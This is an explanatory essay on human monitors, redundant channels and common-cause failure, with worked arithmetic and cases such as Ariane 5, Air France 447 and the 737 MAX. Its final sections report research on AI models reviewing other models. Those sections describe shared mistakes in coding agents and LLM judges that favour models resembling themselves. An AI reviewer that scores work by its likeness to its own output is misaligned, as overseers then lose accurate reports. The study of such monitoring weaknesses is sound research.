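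If the monitor could keep catching 60% of failures, the break-even point would be one failure in 12,000 jobs, but when it catches only 20%, the break-even point is one in 4,000. A monitor whose attention fades therefore stops being useful at a higher failure rate.

A monitor who rarely intervenes will probably also make fewer wrong interventions. This could make the monitor a net benefit in the second case, before counting salary, but only if wrong interventions fell from one in 10,000 jobs to fewer than one in 250,000.

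The share of failures that human monitors catch is the hardest number to measure. A machine that fails once in 100,000 jobs produces only ten failures in a million jobs, so an organisation could take years to learn whether its monitors catch 20% or 60% of them.

### Where the rule can mislead

A single figure for the harm per failure doesn't show how much of that harm comes from rare catastrophes. Suppose one in 100 of the second machine's failures does 5,000 units of harm and the rest do one unit each. The average harm per failure rises to about 51 units, and a monitor who catches 20% of every kind of failure now prevents about twice as much harm as their wrong interventions cause. But if the monitor catches 20% of the ordinary failures and none of the catastrophes, the benefit is still about two units per million jobs, and the monitor does more harm than good.

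The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the monitor would catch a failure that happens once in ten million jobs. An organisation can't learn this from experience. It would have to work out what the catastrophe would look like and how much time it would leave, and then rehearse it with people who don't know when it is coming. A monitor could be worth having even if almost nothing ever goes wrong, as long as the catastrophe would unfold over something like an hour, as a slow leak in a chemical plant might. Most drivers in the take-over studies would have reacted too late to one that was over in two seconds.

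An average failure rate can also combine conditions with very different risks. Suppose 1% of jobs take place in unfamiliar conditions, where the machine fails once in 1,000 jobs, and that elsewhere it fails once in a million. The overall failure rate is then about one in 90,000. A monitor who caught 60% of the failures would be well worth having in the unfamiliar 1%, even though the overall rate would not justify one. Waymo roughly followed this approach when it kept its city cars driverless but put specialists behind the wheel for freeway testing. The approach works only if somebody can tell in advance which jobs are unfamiliar.

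Nobody knows a new machine's failure rate. In the illustration, a monitor who catches 60% of failures stops helping once the rate falls below one in 12,000. By the 3/n rule, the owner would need about 36,000 jobs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Until then, it is reasonable to keep the monitor even if the machine has never failed.

The rule leaves out the information that monitors produce. Suppose a fleet of the second machine does ten million jobs a year and has 100 failures, and monitors watch a million of those jobs. By the earlier figures, the monitors cause 48 units of net harm, but they catch two failures. If their reports help engineers fix a fault that causes half of all failures, the fleet avoids 50 failures a year, which makes up for the monitors' net harm within about a year.

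A recording might provide the same information as live monitoring without giving anyone the chance to intervene wrongly. Recordings work well when a failure leaves an obvious trace, such as a collision or a rejected payment, but less well when the machine produces a plausible wrong answer and records it as a success. Somebody still has to look at a sample of the work, but they can do it the next day, with time to think.

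### Checks, practice and turns at the controls

Car makers already use attention checks, such as cameras that follow the driver's eyes and reminders to hold the wheel. These can help with the first step, noticing, but they don't guarantee the others, since some of the test-track drivers crashed with their eyes on the road. Asking the monitor what is about to happen would test understanding too, although the questions could distract them.

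Better alarms help only with failures that the machine can detect. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took back control about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a visual signal alone, though few experiments made that comparison. A car at 70 mph travels about 44 metres in that time.

When failures don't trigger an alarm, an employer can plant fake ones among the real work. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planted failures keep the monitor from going months without finding anything, and they let the employer estimate what share the monitor catches. Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study caught more failures when the automated routine's performance varied, which is indirect evidence that planting failures would keep people alert. The method suits luggage and paperwork better than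 traffic, where a planted failure could kill somebody.

Practice makes people faster. Zhang and colleagues report that drivers in an experiment were one second faster on their second take-over than on their first. Some of that gain may have come from expecting another take-over, which a driver on an ordinary commute wouldn't. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is discouraging about noticing and deciding, concluding that simple practice can't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

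Letting trainees experience the machine's failures may work better than telling them about the risk. Earlier research found that such training affects how people perform with automation, but none of the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled used it. The pooled results may therefore understate how well people recover from a failure when they have already seen the machine fail.

The most direct remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulator. Participants who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed than participants who never took over. Hancock warns that every handover adds a burden, since people have to take control and give it up again.

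Manual turns also add failures when the machine is much more reliable than the person. If a person fails once in 1,000 jobs and the machine once in 100,000, giving the person just 1% of the jobs would roughly double total failures. Practice in a simulator avoids this, and it can present emergencies that a monitor might otherwise never see. But in the 1996 experiment, people took control of the real task and went straight back to watching it, so a day in a simulator every few months may maintain their skill without improving their attention much in between.

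## How redundant components raise reliability, and why they fail together

A company that can't keep its human monitors alert might install a second machine instead. A spare computer usually costs less than a salary and, unlike a person, doesn't become inattentive after a year without failures. Engineers have long used redundancy to make aircraft and power stations more reliable than their parts. How much redundancy helps depends mainly on whether the components fail together.

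### Standby, parallel and voting arrangements

Engineers call each complete copy of the equipment a *channel*. In a *standby* arrangement, one channel does the work and another, like a hospital's emergency generator, takes over when the first fails. In a *parallel* arrangement, both channels work all the time and either can do the whole job, like two pumps feeding the same cooling pipe. If each pump fails on 1% of occasions and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of occasions, or 1 in 10,000.

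This works for pumps because a failed pump usually just stops. A failed computer may keep running and give a wrong answer, so two computers can disagree with nothing to show which is right. In a *voting* arrangement, three or more channels do the same calculation, and a component called a voter passes on the majority answer.

Two computers are enough if the system can stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a railway control system around Gothenburg that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures to land.

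A rocket can't stop halfway up, so its computers have to keep working. A robotaxi can often stop safely on a quiet street, but stopping on a freeway can be dangerous, as it was when the Waymo car stopped in a lane of US 101. A car on a freeway therefore needs enough working equipment to get itself off the road.

The table compares the arrangements when each channel fails on 1% of occasions, independently of the others.

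| Arrangement | What happens when one channel fails | Chance of losing the function |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | The function stops | 0.01 |
| Two channels that stop if they disagree | The function stops | 0.0199 |
| Two channels in parallel | The other channel carries on | 0.0001 |
| Two-out-of-three voting | The other two outvote it | 0.0003 |

A pair of channels that stops when the two disagree loses its function about twice as often as a single channel, because either channel can stop it. But it acts on a wrong answer only if both channels are wrong in the same way. This design suits a railway signal, because trains can stop safely when it fails, but it is dangerous in a rocket, which cannot safely stop in flight.

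### The arithmetic of two out of three

A two-out-of-three system fails when at least two of its channels fail. Call the channels A, B and C, and let p be the probability that any one of them fails. The probability that A and B fail while C works is p²(1 − p). The failed pair could also be A and C, or B and C, so the probability that exactly two fail is 3p²(1 − p). The probability that all three fail is p³. Adding these gives

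3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.01, the voted system fails with probability 0.000298, making it about 34 times less likely to fail than a single channel. But voting only helps if each channel is right more often than wrong. With p = 0.6, the voted system fails with probability 0.648, more often than a single channel.

### The beta factor

The 34-fold improvement requires the channels to fail independently. In a *common-cause failure*, several channels fail together for one shared reason, such as a flood in the room that houses them all. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, as perhaps the most commonly used way to account for these failures.

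The model divides each channel's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from common causes, which disable every channel at once, and the rest are independent. The probability of a common-cause failure is therefore βp, and voting does nothing to reduce it. The independent failures have probability (1 − β)p per channel, and the voting formula applies to them as before. The system's failure probability is approximately

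βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³.

If p = 0.01 and β = 10%, common causes contribute 0.001 to the system's failure probability and independent failures contribute about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, so the system is only about eight times less likely to fail than one channel.

| Share of failures from common causes (β) | Failure probability with two-out-of-three voting | Improvement over one channel | Most that any number of channels could achieve |
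|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00030 | 34 times | No limit |
| 1% | 0.00039 | 26 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 0.00077 | 13 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.00124 | 8 times | 10 times |

The last column is 1/β, because the system can never fail less often than its common causes occur. Five channels that needed a majority of three would be about 1,000 times more reliable than one if their failures were independent, but only 9.9 times more reliable with a β of 10%. Once common causes produce most system failures, halving β improves reliability more than adding two channels.

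The model is somewhat pessimistic, since a real common cause may disable two channels and spare the third. Choosing β is the bigger difficulty. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that leads to a value of 0.5% to 5% for the computers that process the signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and equipment such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. An older checklist can give values as high as 30%.

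The American nuclear industry has some of the best measurements of how often redundant components fail together. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, estimate that for one kind of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failures disabled two pumps together. When the cause was environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature, the share was about 3.5%. American plants recorded 164 common-cause events of all kinds in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, a fall from about 33 a year to about three. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves engineers with less and less data for estimating how often components fail together.

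### What the channels have in common

A common-cause failure needs a *root cause*, which starts the trouble, and a *coupling factor*, which spreads it to several channels. Rausand and Lundteigen give the example of two pressure sensors that fail to detect dangerously high pressure. Solids may have plugged the pipe that both sensors share, or someone may have miscalibrated both. A third sensor on the same pipe, calibrated by the same technician, would probably have failed too.

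Shared power is an obvious coupling factor, since three computers on one supply will all stop when it fails. Separate supplies remove that coupling, but heat or smoke could still reach all three computers if they are in the same cabinet. Shared sensors are harder to notice. If three computers use the same camera image to control braking, glare that hides a pedestrian may cause all three to classify the road as empty.

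Maintenance can cause even well-separated channels to fail together, because the same people usually service every channel and follow the same manual. One remedy is to have different technicians service different channels, or to service them on different days so that a mistake can show up before it is repeated. Neither would help if the specification were wrong, because three teams could implement it in three different ways and all three systems would still do the wrong thing.

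Shared training data may also cause AI models to fail together. Competing companies may train their models on many of the same web pages, so the models may learn the same misconception. This can weaken both voting among models and the use of one model to review another's work. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes voting among models with different training data, designs and suppliers to make shared mistakes less likely, but it doesn't test whether those differences would be enough.

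### Ariane 5's identical backup

The European rocket Ariane 5 had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, both failed for the same reason. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), their software came from Ariane 4 and included a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one result became too large for the space the software allowed for it.

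The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after such an error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed one data cycle (a fraction of a second) later. The main computer treated the active unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

Neither unit had a hardware fault. The Board explained that engineers on the Ariane programme had prepared for random hardware failures, which a spare can handle, and had assumed that software was correct until shown to be faulty. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct. It also noted that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates instead of shutting down. Shutting down is a reasonable response to a broken part, but here it switched off both units.

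### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

Ariane's engineers used two copies of one program, which raises the question of whether two different programs would have been safer. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes, and the system takes a vote on the programs' outputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the success of redundant hardware doesn't show that redundant software will work too. Copies of a hardware component wear out at different times, whereas software fails because of design mistakes.

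Knight and Leveson published the best-known test in 1986. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to use radar data and a set of parameters to check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on the same million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

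Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed at once. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a later analysis on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code.

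Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes. Some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. The program by the student with the most experience of this kind of programming had several of the shared faults.

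Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded only that a voted system may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that the method never works. They had tested one small task, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

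### Some inputs are hard for everyone

People who work separately can still fail on the same problems because some problems are harder than others. Even if students don't copy in an exam, many of them will get the hardest question wrong. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this idea mathematically in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*.

For each possible input x, let θ(x) be the share of all potential programmers whose programs would fail on it. A randomly chosen program fails with a probability equal to the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)², so the probability that both fail on a random input is

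average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

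In each row of the next table, a single program fails on 1% of inputs. The rows differ only in how those failures are spread.

| Which inputs are hard | Failure probability with two-out-of-three voting |
|---|---|
| 1% of programs fail on every input | 0.0003 |
| 10% of programs fail on one input in 10 | 0.0028 |
| 50% of programs fail on one input in 50 | 0.0100 |
| 80% of programs fail on one input in 80 | 0.0112 |

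Voting doesn't help in the third row, and it makes the system worse in the last row because the wrong programs usually outvote the right ones on the hard inputs. A developer who knows only that each program is 99% reliable can't tell which row applies.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later argued that teams using different development methods might do better, because an input that is hard with one method could be easy with another. This would be difficult to prove for a very reliable system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion runs. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30 billion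 runs without a joint failure to show that the rate is that low.

### The experiment repeated with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models running in five agent systems, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations. Twelve didn't deliver a program, five delivered one that crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 admission tests. The other 48 programs went on to a million random tests.

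Two or more programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The Shape of Code reanalysed the results and got slightly different counts, but also found far more joint failures than independence would produce.

The agents' programs failed together about four times as often as expected by chance, compared with ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the agents' mistakes were more independent, because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Within each language, the ratio ranged from about 17 for Python to 155 for Pascal.

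Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), a circle of radius 5 is big enough, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

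The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, the two programs failed exactly the same tests in 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agent systems and 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system. Changing the supplier therefore helped only a little.

Even so, voting reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs and calculated how often at least two members of each group failed on the same test.

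| | Single programs | Voted groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| With no observed failure | 27 (56%) | 11,844 (68%) |
| Mean failures in a million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Median failures | 0 | 0 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

If failures were independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million tests, so 131 failures is far more than the theory predicts. It is still only about a third as many as the average single program had, so voting does help, but much less than the independence formula suggests.

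The benefit also varied widely between groups, which the average does not show. The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A group with two or three of those programs therefore failed at least 419 times, while nearly all other groups never failed. Voting helped only slightly against this most important shared mistake, because a randomly chosen single program had a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, and a randomly chosen group still had a 31% chance of containing at least two.

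Most of the improvement came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the mean would be about 173 failures for single programs and 123 for groups of three. Voting is useful when nobody knows which program is very bad, because it protects against choosing that one. But none of the 11 admitted programs written with Codex failed, so choosing a better source would have helped more than voting among the whole collection.

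The experiment used one small specification and a single attempt by each configuration. The specification has been in print since the 1980s, so the models may have learned from text about it. The failure counts also depend on a reference program, which the researchers wrote and checked with 82 tests. Two of the conditions were ambiguous about how to compare angles, and some programs were counted as failures because they followed a different reading. Most real work has no reference program, and many tasks, such as choosing a path through traffic, have several acceptable answers.

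### What diversity costs

Writing three programs cost about three times as much as writing one, which kept N-version programming mostly confined to safety-critical systems. Coding agents have made programs cheap to write, but someone still has to test and fix all three, and update them whenever the requirements change. Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to triplicate all their software, and that most would do it only for the functions whose failure would cause the most damage.

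Different equipment also needs different spare parts and procedures, and gives technicians more ways to make a mistake. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity for this reason, although the IEC 61508 checklist gives credit for it. A plant could reduce common-cause failures by installing two makes of valve, but lose some of the benefit because its staff know neither make as well as they would know a single one.

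Varying the specification is harder still. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three specification languages, but one person had written all three. If that person had misunderstood the task, the misunderstanding would probably have reached every program.

Comparing the programs before putting one into service also makes use of diversity and takes fewer resources. In the agents' experiment, 30 of the 48 programs handled the 419 difficult tests differently from the 18 that failed, so running them all side by side would have revealed the circle mistake. A developer could then have corrected it and used a single program. Like voting, comparison can't reveal a mistake that every program shares.

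### When the switch or the voter fails

Redundancy adds components that can also fail. A standby system has to detect that the active channel has failed and then switch to the backup. If each channel fails on 1% of occasions and the switch works perfectly, the pair fails on about one occasion in 10,000. If the switch works only 95% of the time, the pair fails about six times as often. A switch can also disconnect a healthy channel by mistake.

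The standby channel may also have failed months earlier without anyone noticing, because nobody was using it. If it fails once every ten years on average and staff test it once a year, there is about a 5% chance that it won't work when they need it. Monthly tests reduce the chance to about 0.4%, provided the tests don't cause damage.

A voter has no backup unless engineers duplicate it too. In the example with a β of 10%, a voter that fails once in 1,000 occasions would raise the system's failure probability from about 0.0012 to 0.0022, and the improvement over one channel would fall from eightfold to less than fivefold. Engineers therefore try to keep voters very simple.

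It is hard to keep the voter simple when the channels give complicated answers. Three driving programs might suggest braking, steering left and steering right, which leaves the voter without a majority. Averaging the steering commands could send the car straight into the obstacle, like the wheelchair in Trautman's example. deVadoss and Artzt suggest making the programs choose from a short list of actions. They also point out that a system needs four channels rather than three, and several rounds of messages, to tolerate one channel that sends different answers to different recipients. The channels may have to wait for each other at every step, and a car about to hit something has little time to wait.

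Even a working voter can produce a bad decision when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. deVadoss and Artzt imagine five driving programs classifying an object on the road. Four identify a plastic bag and one identifies a person, so the car drives on. They present this as the system correctly overruling a faulty program. But if the fifth program uses a different sensor, it may be the only one that has detected a real person. Letting any one program stop the car would be safer for pedestrians, but the car would brake for more plastic bags and drivers behind might run into it.

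A voting system also becomes less reliable after its first failure, even though it seems to work normally. Once one of the three channels has failed permanently, the other two must both be right to form a majority. If each working channel has a probability p = 0.01 of failing on a given occasion, the chance of losing the function rises from 0.0003 to about 0.02, twice that of a single channel. The three channels are worth their cost only if something reports the first failure and somebody repairs it before the second.

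## How redundancy changes human oversight

A person usually repairs the first failure, and may also be the last backup once every channel has failed. Treating that person as one more parallel component works only if their miss rate describes the failures that actually reach them. Redundancy changes which failures those are, and the person has to notice them in time to act. If the machine fails on 1% of occasions and the person misses 10% of its failures, only one occasion in 1,000 should end badly, but that estimate may be wrong if the 10% comes from a different mix of failures.

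### The failures that are left

Voting removes most failures that affect a single channel but leaves common-cause failures, which may also disable whatever the person relies on to notice them. The table uses the channels from the previous section, which each fail on 1% of occasions, with a tenth of those failures coming from common causes. It assumes that a person catches 90% of independent failures and 30% of common-cause ones, but both of these catch rates are invented.

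| Per 100,000 occasions | One channel | Two-out-of-three voting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 900 | 24 |
| Common-cause failures | 100 | 100 |
| Failures the person catches | 840 (84%) | 52 (42%) |
| Failures that get through | 160 | 72 |

Voting more than halves the failures that get through, so it is well worth having. But the person's success rate also halves, even though they are as able and attentive as before. A manager who assumed the 84% measured on the old machine still applied would expect about 20 failures to get through, when 72 actually do. The person also deals with 124 failures instead of 1,000, so they get much less practice.

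### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 had three pitot probes, tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, but a single cause disabled all of them. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes as the Airbus A330 flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report, the flight control system responded as designed. It rejected the unreliable speeds, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The pilots therefore had to take over just after the aircraft had lost its speed readings and some of its safeguards.

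The pilots had far longer to respond than a driver does in an emergency. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft went from cruising at 35,000 feet to hitting the Atlantic in about four and a half minutes. The speed readings came back after about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. All 228 people on board died.

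The crew never connected the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, according to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigator. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) reports that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Airbus and Air France already knew the speed probes were vulnerable to icing and had begun modifying them, though not yet on this aircraft, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*.

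A fourth probe of the same design would probably have iced up too. To protect against a common cause of failure, engineers want a different kind of backup, and the pilots were one. In principle, they could have held a suitable pitch and engine power until the airspeed readings returned. They had enough time and a flyable aircraft, but they didn't understand what had happened. An airline that relies on pilots as a backup has to train them for the loss of all the probes together, because that is when the automation will hand over control.

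### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but flight software called MCAS used only one of them on each flight. MCAS pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. If the reading was false, Boeing counted on the pilots to notice that part of the tail was moving by itself and switch off the motor that moved it.

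On 29 October 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air jet read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. After another false reading the following March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board explained why Boeing's tests had not disproved its assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and made the tail surface move by itself, but it had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause this in service. A false reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. Real crews therefore had to identify the problem amid several alarms that the test pilots had not faced.

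Even the right response could fail. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the motor, according to their country's investigators, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface with the hand-turned wheel. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The automation on flight 447 had no reliable speed readings left, so there was little alternative to handing control to the pilots. But the MAX already carried a second sensor that could have exposed the false reading. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares the two sensors and stays off if they differ too much. This comparison is simpler and more dependable than asking pilots to diagnose the fault within seconds. It is hard to justify using a person as the only backup when a machine can easily make the check.

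### How a good backup hides a fault

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had dealt with the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor and flew on to Jakarta. The human backup worked, but this also helped to hide the danger. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's written report did not mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the motor. Maintenance engineers therefore worked on what seemed a milder problem, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the same bad sensor.

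Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it, so operators see nothing unusual until it is too late to regain control.

Suppose a system has three voting channels, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking permanently on any day, independently of the others. On average, one breaks after about 333 days. Nobody notices, because the other two outvote it. A second breaks about 500 days later, and the system fails. Its operator has seen 833 days of perfect service, but the system had no spare for the last 60% of that time. An operator who judged the system only by its output would keep gaining trust in it until it failed.

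A single channel would last 1,000 days on average. Three channels that nobody repairs are less likely than one to fail in the first year, but they fail sooner on average. If an alarm reports each broken channel and a technician repairs it in about a day, the average time to failure rises to more than 450 years.

### When two machines disagree

Comparing channels can also show a person which cases to check. Suppose two programs each misclassify 100 of 10,000 invoices, and ten of those mistakes are identical. The programs then disagree about 180 invoices. A clerk who checks only those reads less than 2% of the invoices and can correct 90 of the first program's 100 mistakes. This should also be easier than watching for rare failures, because every invoice the clerk opens was misclassified by one of the programs.

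Both programs agree on the ten shared mistakes, so the clerk has even less reason to look at them than with a single program. Checking a random sample of the agreed invoices helps only a little, since a sample of 500 would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten.

The person also has to learn of the disagreement in a form they can use. Boeing intended the MAX to warn pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which the Lion Air jet didn't have. On flight 447, the computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, and the French investigators listed the lack of a clear display of this as one possible reason for the crew's confusion. Both crews had to work out the fault from its effects, although their equipment held information that would have helped them identify it.

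### Two people watching one machine

An organisation that doubts its human monitor may add a second one. If each person independently caught 60% of failures, the pair would catch 84%. However, people may make less effort when they know somebody else is monitoring the same system, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) measured how redundancy changes human oversight in a study of 36 people, nearly all of them students. They did three tasks in a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One task was to check an automated system's diagnoses by opening the raw readings behind them. Some participants were solely responsible for this check, while others shared it with a partner on the other side of a screen and knew that only the team's result counted.

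People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85 each. Between them, the two partners checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, but this gain over one person could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person.

The arithmetic gives a slightly kinder picture. If both partners had checked as often as people did alone, and independently, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. By that measure, loafing removed about half of the possible gain. To work out when the whole gain disappears, let a be the share of cases that one person checks alone, and s the share that each of two people checks when they share the job. The second person adds coverage as long as

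1 − (1 − s)² > a, or s > 1 − √(1 − a).

In the experiment, a was 78%, so s had to stay above 53%. It was 59%, only six percentage points higher. That margin may also shrink with time, because people working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. After the first two of the 12 blocks, the pairs' advantage had almost vanished.

The automation never failed during the experiment, so the researchers could measure how often people checked it but not how many faults they missed. Participants were also scored only as a team, which made it easy to leave work to a partner. An employer who recorded each person's checks separately might see less loafing. But in a study of actual errors that Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, two-person crews missed failures and followed bad automated advice about as often as people working alone.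 A 2001 study by Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and others found no obvious benefit from teamwork among professional aircrews either.

### Sagan's argument about safeguards

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons and accidents, made a broader case against adding safeguards in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites. With more guards, each may put in less effort, and any new guard might secretly help a thief. Managers of a well-guarded site may also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

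Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation of Sagan's in which each added person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. If one guard alone would stop 90% of intruders and the drop is 15 percentage points per added guard, two or three guards together would stop about 94%, four would stop 91%, and five only 83%. The 15-point drop is assumed rather than measured, but the example shows that adding people can reduce safety even if they are all honest.

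The space shuttle Challenger disaster is the standard example of a backup encouraging people to take risks. The joints in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and engineers had seen hot gas damage the first seal on earlier flights. NASA formally stopped counting the second seal as a reliable backup in 1982, but many of the people involved were still reassured by it. The shuttle kept flying until a joint failed in January 1986, killing the crew of seven.

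It is hard to know how NASA would have behaved without the second seal, and nobody has measured how often safeguards lead people to take risks. Still, an organisation can guard against this part of the problem with little extra effort. When it adds a backup, it can avoid running faster or inspecting less until the backup has been shown to work.

### AI systems that check AI systems

Checking AI models' work takes people a lot of time, so companies increasingly have one model review another. The reviewer doesn't get bored or assume a colleague will do the checking. But it adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews, and the coding-agent replication of Knight and Leveson's experiment found many shared mistakes.

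Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from ordinary agreement. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. An established measure, error consistency, compares the agreement that researchers observe with this figure:

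(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models were both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the score would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they are always right or wrong together.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gave and how confident it was. They applied it to 130 language models answering two sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and found that the more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

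In a second experiment, nine models judged whether other models' free-text answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%), so a company relying on that judge would have preferred the weaker model.

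Goel and colleagues tested models that are now well behind the best and measured similarity with multiple-choice questions, so the trend they found may not hold for today's agents working on long tasks. It still complicates plans to gradually replace human checkers as AI improves, because a better reviewer makes fewer mistakes but may share a larger proportion of them with the model it is checking. The reviewer's approval could also lead the person supervising both to stop checking their work.

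### Choosing reviewers that fail differently

It would help to know in advance which models are likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou tried to predict this from ordinary writing in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the answers from each pair of models together, as in a zip file. If two texts share many patterns, the second adds little to the size of the file. They corrected for how often each character appeared and used the result to measure how differently two models write.

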